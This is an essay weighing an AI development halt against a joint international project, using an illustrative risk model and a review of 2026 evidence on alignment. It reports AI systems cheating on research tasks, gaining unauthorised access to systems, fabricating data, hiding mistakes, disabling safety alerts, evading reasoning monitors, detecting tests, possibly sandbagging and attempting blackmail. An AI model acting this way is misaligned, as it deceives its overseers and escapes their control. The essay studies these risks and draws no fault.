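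Other critics have asked why governments that could agree on Plan A would not go further and dismantle the factories that make AI chips. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he was unsure because a covert project would be more of a threat if everyone else had stopped. One person who spent months working on *AI 2040* does not think it is the best plan he has seen. He would prefer either a shutdown of more than 25 years or a version that tightly restricts compute and lets software improve slowly, which he thinks could gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

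### Why the rankings differ

| Analysis | What it compares | How it judges | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The December 2024 comparison | Three strategies | Alignment difficulty and time until AGI | A moratorium if alignment is hard and AGI is near |
| Barnett and Scher | Four scenarios | Loss of control, misuse, war and lock-in | An Off Switch, then a halt |
| Greenblatt | Five plans | Political will and time for safety work | International cooperation lasting ten years |
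| *AI 2040* | Five plans | A detailed scenario and its authors' estimates | A US–Chinese slowdown with many developers |

These rankings are structured judgements, not measurements. A table of ratings or a long scenario makes the assumptions easier to see but can't show that they are true. *AI 2040* is especially hard to test because it mixes what its authors want with what they think would realistically happen. Richard Ngo, who helped improve it before publication, calls it an optimistic forecast and says the two can be hard to tell apart. Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction, also quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, was that "too many low probability things have to go right", although he decided that this was because the problem was so hard.

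These analyses also represent fewer independent opinions than their number suggests. *AI 2040* has six named authors, including Greenblatt, according to *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Barnett and Scher describe the December 2024 comparison as one of the two earlier works most similar to theirs. All the analyses draw on the same small community of people who take AI takeover seriously, so their agreement that racing is dangerous is weaker evidence than agreement among four unconnected groups would be.

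Much of the disagreement comes from the authors' prior beliefs about alignment. Barnett and Scher assume that superintelligence built soon would probably escape human control, which helps explain why they rate every scenario except a halt as too dangerous. The December 2024 comparison takes no position on difficulty and therefore has no single winner. The author who gives Plan A a 95% chance calls alignment "very hard but solvable" and expects AI to do most of the alignment work. If he shared Soares's doubts about that work, he would have to lower the 95% substantially and would lose his main reason for preferring Plan A to a longer halt.

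## How the answer changes with the difficulty of alignment

Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is, so this section works out which option would be safer at each level of difficulty. A model with three probabilities is enough to show how the answer changes. All its values are invented for illustration.

### A small model

Let a be the chance that a joint project builds a misaligned system that causes a catastrophe. Let s be the chance that a global halt collapses before researchers solve alignment, and r the chance that development after the collapse ends in the same kind of catastrophe. Assuming that people go on to build AGI safely if the halt holds, the risk under a halt is s × r. The project is safer when a is less than s × r.

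In the table below, the halt has an even chance of collapsing, so s is 50%.

| Difficulty | Risk under the project (a) | Risk after a collapse (r) | Risk under a halt (s × r) | Safer option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 10% | 5% | Project |
| Moderate | 15% | 50% | 25% | Project |
| Hard | 60% | 90% | 45% | Halt |
| Unsolvable | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | about 50% | Halt |

Harder alignment makes both options more dangerous, so the choice between them depends on how much safer the project is than the race that would follow if a halt collapsed. If alignment is easy, the project is a fifth as risky as the race. If it is hard, the project is two-thirds as risky, because a careful monopoly can avoid haste but can't do much about a flaw in methods that every developer shares. The project is better than a halt only if this fraction is smaller than the chance that the halt collapses.

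### Harder alignment needs a longer halt

The first table gives every halt the same chance of collapse, which can't be right. If alignment is hard, the halt has to last for decades, so it is more likely to collapse at some point. The next table assumes a 50% chance of collapse in each decade, an AI Futures Project researcher's estimate for a different deal. It also assumes alignment would take two years if it is easy, ten if moderate and thirty if hard. The last row covers only the first thirty years of a halt that would never end.

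| Difficulty | Chance that the halt collapses (s) | Risk under a halt | Risk under the project | Safer option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13% | 1.3% | 2% | Halt, barely |
| Moderate | 50% | 25% | 15% | Project |
| Hard | 87.5% | 79% | 60% | Project |
| Unsolvable | 87.5% | about 87.5% | nearly 100% | Halt |

Hard alignment now favours the project, by 60% to 79%. Someone who believes present methods would probably fail can therefore still have a good reason to prefer a joint project, if they also think no halt would last long enough. The December 2024 comparison favoured a moratorium when alignment is hard, but it assumed that a moratorium was feasible.

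With these values for a and r, a halt is better in the hard case if its chance of collapsing is below two-thirds. If the chance of collapse is 50% per decade, the cumulative chance reaches two-thirds after about 16 years. A thirty-year halt would be better only if the chance were below about 31% per decade. At 20% per decade, its total risk would be 44%, compared with 60% for the project.

If alignment is unsolvable in practice, the advantage of a halt is only temporary. A halt with a 50% chance of collapsing each decade would last about 14 years on average, and the chance that it collapses within a century is 99.9%. Everyone would still gain those years of life, and governments might use them to find a more stable arrangement. A joint project would be better only if its board recognised that the problem was unsolvable and never built a superintelligence, in which case *a* would be far below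 100%.

### Adding what the model leaves out

The model leaves out projects outside the agreement. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a holdout or covert project builds AGI first, with the same risk as development after a collapse. In the hard case, the joint project's total risk rises from 60% to 66%. The halt's rises from 45% to 54% in the first table and from 79% to 81% in the second, so the halt is still safer in the first table and the joint project in the second. But a covert project could take the lead more easily under a halt, when the frontier isn't advancing. If its chance of building AGI first were 40% under a halt and 20% under a joint project, the risks in the first table would be almost equal, at 63% for the halt and 66% for the joint project.

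The treaty behind the joint project can collapse too. If the project needs ten years and its treaty has a 50% chance of breaking down in that time, its total risk in the hard case is half of 90% plus half of 60%, or 75%. That is only four percentage points safer than the thirty-year halt. The project's supporters therefore need a treaty that lasts longer than a halt would, or a project that finishes sooner, which is hard to do carefully.

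Research done during a halt could reverse the result in the second table. At this rate of collapse, a thirty-year halt that fails lasts about ten years on average, by which time alignment researchers might have done a third of the work. If the danger fell steadily from 90% to zero over the thirty years, the halt's risk would be about 52% instead of 79%, making it safer than the project. But if the crucial idea arrived only at the end, the first twenty-nine years might hardly reduce the danger. People who expect alignment to take decades of cumulative work therefore have less reason to fear a collapse than people who are waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

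A collapse could also leave the world worse off than before the halt. Forethought points out that a build-up of compute and methods would let more companies and countries start a very fast intelligence explosion, and would make the explosion faster. A government that feared someone else was about to start one would be tempted to go first, so the build-up could raise both s and r. If alignment is hard, r is already 90%, and raising it to 100% would increase the halt's risk in the first table from 45% to 50%, which is still lower than the project's. If alignment is easy, r could rise from 10% to 50%, which would increase the halt's risk in the second table from 1.3% to 6.5%, more than three times the project's.

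Carlsmith estimates that, to be worthwhile, each extra year of delay must reduce the risk of misalignment by about 0.1 percentage points if humanity's long-term future matters most, or by about 1 point if only people alive today count. In the first table, the halt is 15 points safer than the project when alignment is hard. That would justify about 150 extra years of delay on the long-term view, but about 15 on the view that counts only people alive today. When alignment is easy, the halt is less than one point safer in the second table, so someone who holds the second view would give up that advantage to have AGI a year sooner.

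The model also only compares the two options and doesn't show that either is safe enough. In the hard case, even the lowest risk in either table is 45%, which hardly anyone would accept if they had a choice.

### Evidence that present methods work

AI companies have begun to publish estimates of the danger from their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers more capable models and calls it "very unlikely" that they have severe, undetected misalignment that shows up in most situations. The company bases this judgement partly on experience with earlier models and partly on deliberately training some models to be misaligned.

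Anthropic has nevertheless become less confident. In August 2026 it raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Webull, Anthropic had seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and incidents during cybersecurity tests had added to its uncertainty.

Outside reviewers have checked some of this. For METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI systems that do AI research. METR agrees that the catastrophic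 risk from models available in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An experiment by Anthropic provides more direct evidence about whether AI can help solve alignment. The company had its Claude models look for ways to correct ten common faults in other models, including deception and flattery. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it, tested the result and tried again. A second AI read each proposal and blocked forbidden shortcuts, such as copying Claude's behaviour into the other model.

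Claude found improvements for all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six experienced researchers, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their proposals.

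In another test, a weaker Claude model worked on an early version of a stronger one, before most of the stronger model's normal alignment training. After 60 hours the weaker model had closed 65% of the gap, while the version Anthropic released had closed 72%. If AI systems could keep correcting their successors this way, thirty years of alignment research might take much less time, and a hard alignment problem might turn out to be only moderately hard in practice.

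In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also found that AI agents could outperform human researchers, in their case at training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. Humans supervising a superintelligence would be in a similar position to the weaker model.

However, the automated researchers were not entirely trustworthy. Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records (2.4%) of Claude's work on the ten faults. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of these attempts, because the model still tended to reveal its cheating in its written reasoning.

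### Evidence that models exceed their authority

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then screened about 481 million records for signs of internet access and found no other case as serious. These incidents are evidence of both poor test design and misalignment, but it is hard to say how strong the evidence is for either.

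In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of concerning behaviour. According to Wheatley's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026), the agents had made up data, put files on the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes. OpenAI conceded that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In October it disclosed that agents doing coding work had weakened or switched off alerts meant to catch misbehaving models. The company did not yet have a satisfying explanation, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

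Newer models can also behave better than older ones, but this is reassuring only if developers can still tell whether the good behaviour is genuine. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with its predecessor. Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope, and it received about half as many warnings for serious misalignment in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But it was also better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors, and less likely to reveal anything incriminating in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

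### Why this may not carry over to superintelligence

A model can be low-risk because developers have aligned it well or because it is too weak to do much damage. Only the first would be evidence that alignment is easy. Even if a weak model is well aligned, alignment could still be hard if present methods fail on more capable models.

Suppose a government thinks alignment is equally likely to be moderate or hard, and expects good test results with 80% probability if it is moderate and 60% if it is hard. If the results are good, the government's estimate of the chance that alignment is hard should fall from 50% to 43%. This change is useful but far too small to settle the matter. The same is true of bad results if they would be common at both levels of difficulty.

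Test results are even weaker evidence if models can detect that they are being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI for deceptive behaviour, found signs that Astra had detected the test in 41.1% of samples when it was reasoning at length. This doesn't mean that Astra would otherwise have misbehaved. But according to Transformer, OpenAI admitted that it probably couldn't tell if Astra deliberately underperformed.

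Developers can also correct a known fault without removing its cause. In one 2025 experiment with a fictional company, the model Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that several later Claude models never did so in the same test, but Anthropic warned that they might have learned about the test beforehand. Researchers have since found other faults in simulations, such as sabotaging code and covering up fraud. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs and hid 11 of them. The researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble, so these figures don't show how often the models misbehave in everyday use.

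Anthropic's automated researchers could improve their methods because each attempt received a score, but there may be no trustworthy way to score attempts to align a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A method that works on a model 4.7 times larger is encouraging, but a superintelligence might differ from present models in more than size. It might also consist of many systems working together, and Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents can be more effective but less aligned than single agents.

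Evidence of failure is limited in the same way, so not every incident in 2026 proves that alignment is hard. Scher and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to align a superintelligence soon because they have failed at easier tasks, such as stopping users from tricking models into breaking their rules. But OpenAI says that Astra resists such tricks much better than its predecessor did. Ordinary engineering may fix some present failures, and a more capable model might understand its instructions better.

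The evidence therefore suggests that alignment is less likely to be easy than developers might have hoped, but it isn't enough to tell reliably whether alignment is moderately difficult or hard. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi considers both of those cases for Anthropic. He thinks its approach is great if the problems are difficult but the approach can handle them, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder.

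### Choosing without knowing the level

A government that doesn't know how hard alignment is can average the risks over all four levels. If it thinks each level equally likely, the project's average risk in the model is 44%. The halt's average depends on how durable it is.

| Chance that the halt collapses per decade | Average risk under a halt | Average risk under the project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 44% |
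| 20% | 26% | 44% |
| 50% | 48% | 44% |

The two options are equally risky when the halt has about a 43% chance of collapsing per decade. A government in this position might learn more by studying how to make a treaty last than by arguing about whether alignment is moderate or hard. Its choice would still depend on how likely it thought each level of difficulty was. If it ruled out hard alignment and thought easy and moderate equally likely, the project would have an average risk of about 9%, and a halt with a 50% chance of collapsing per decade would have an average risk of about 13%.

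It could also halt for five years and then decide again, which would keep a later joint project possible. At a collapse rate of 50% a decade, a five-year halt has a 29% chance of collapsing. With equal odds on the four levels of difficulty, waiting would still be worthwhile if it reduced the project's later average risk from 44% to below 37%. At a collapse rate of 20% a decade, reducing the risk to 42% would be enough. The delay could achieve this by improving alignment methods, or by producing evidence that persuaded the project not to build a superintelligence at all.

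This works only if people learn something in those five years. Researchers could use existing models to test whether evidence from weaker models carries over to stronger ones. They could develop an alignment method on older models, predict in writing how it would fail on newer ones, and then check. If their predictions were accurate across several generations, a small further step might be justified. If the newer models kept failing in unexpected ways, the government should raise its estimate of the difficulty and extend the halt if it could. It would need to decide beforehand which results would justify going ahead, because after five years there would be strong pressure to interpret almost any result as good news.
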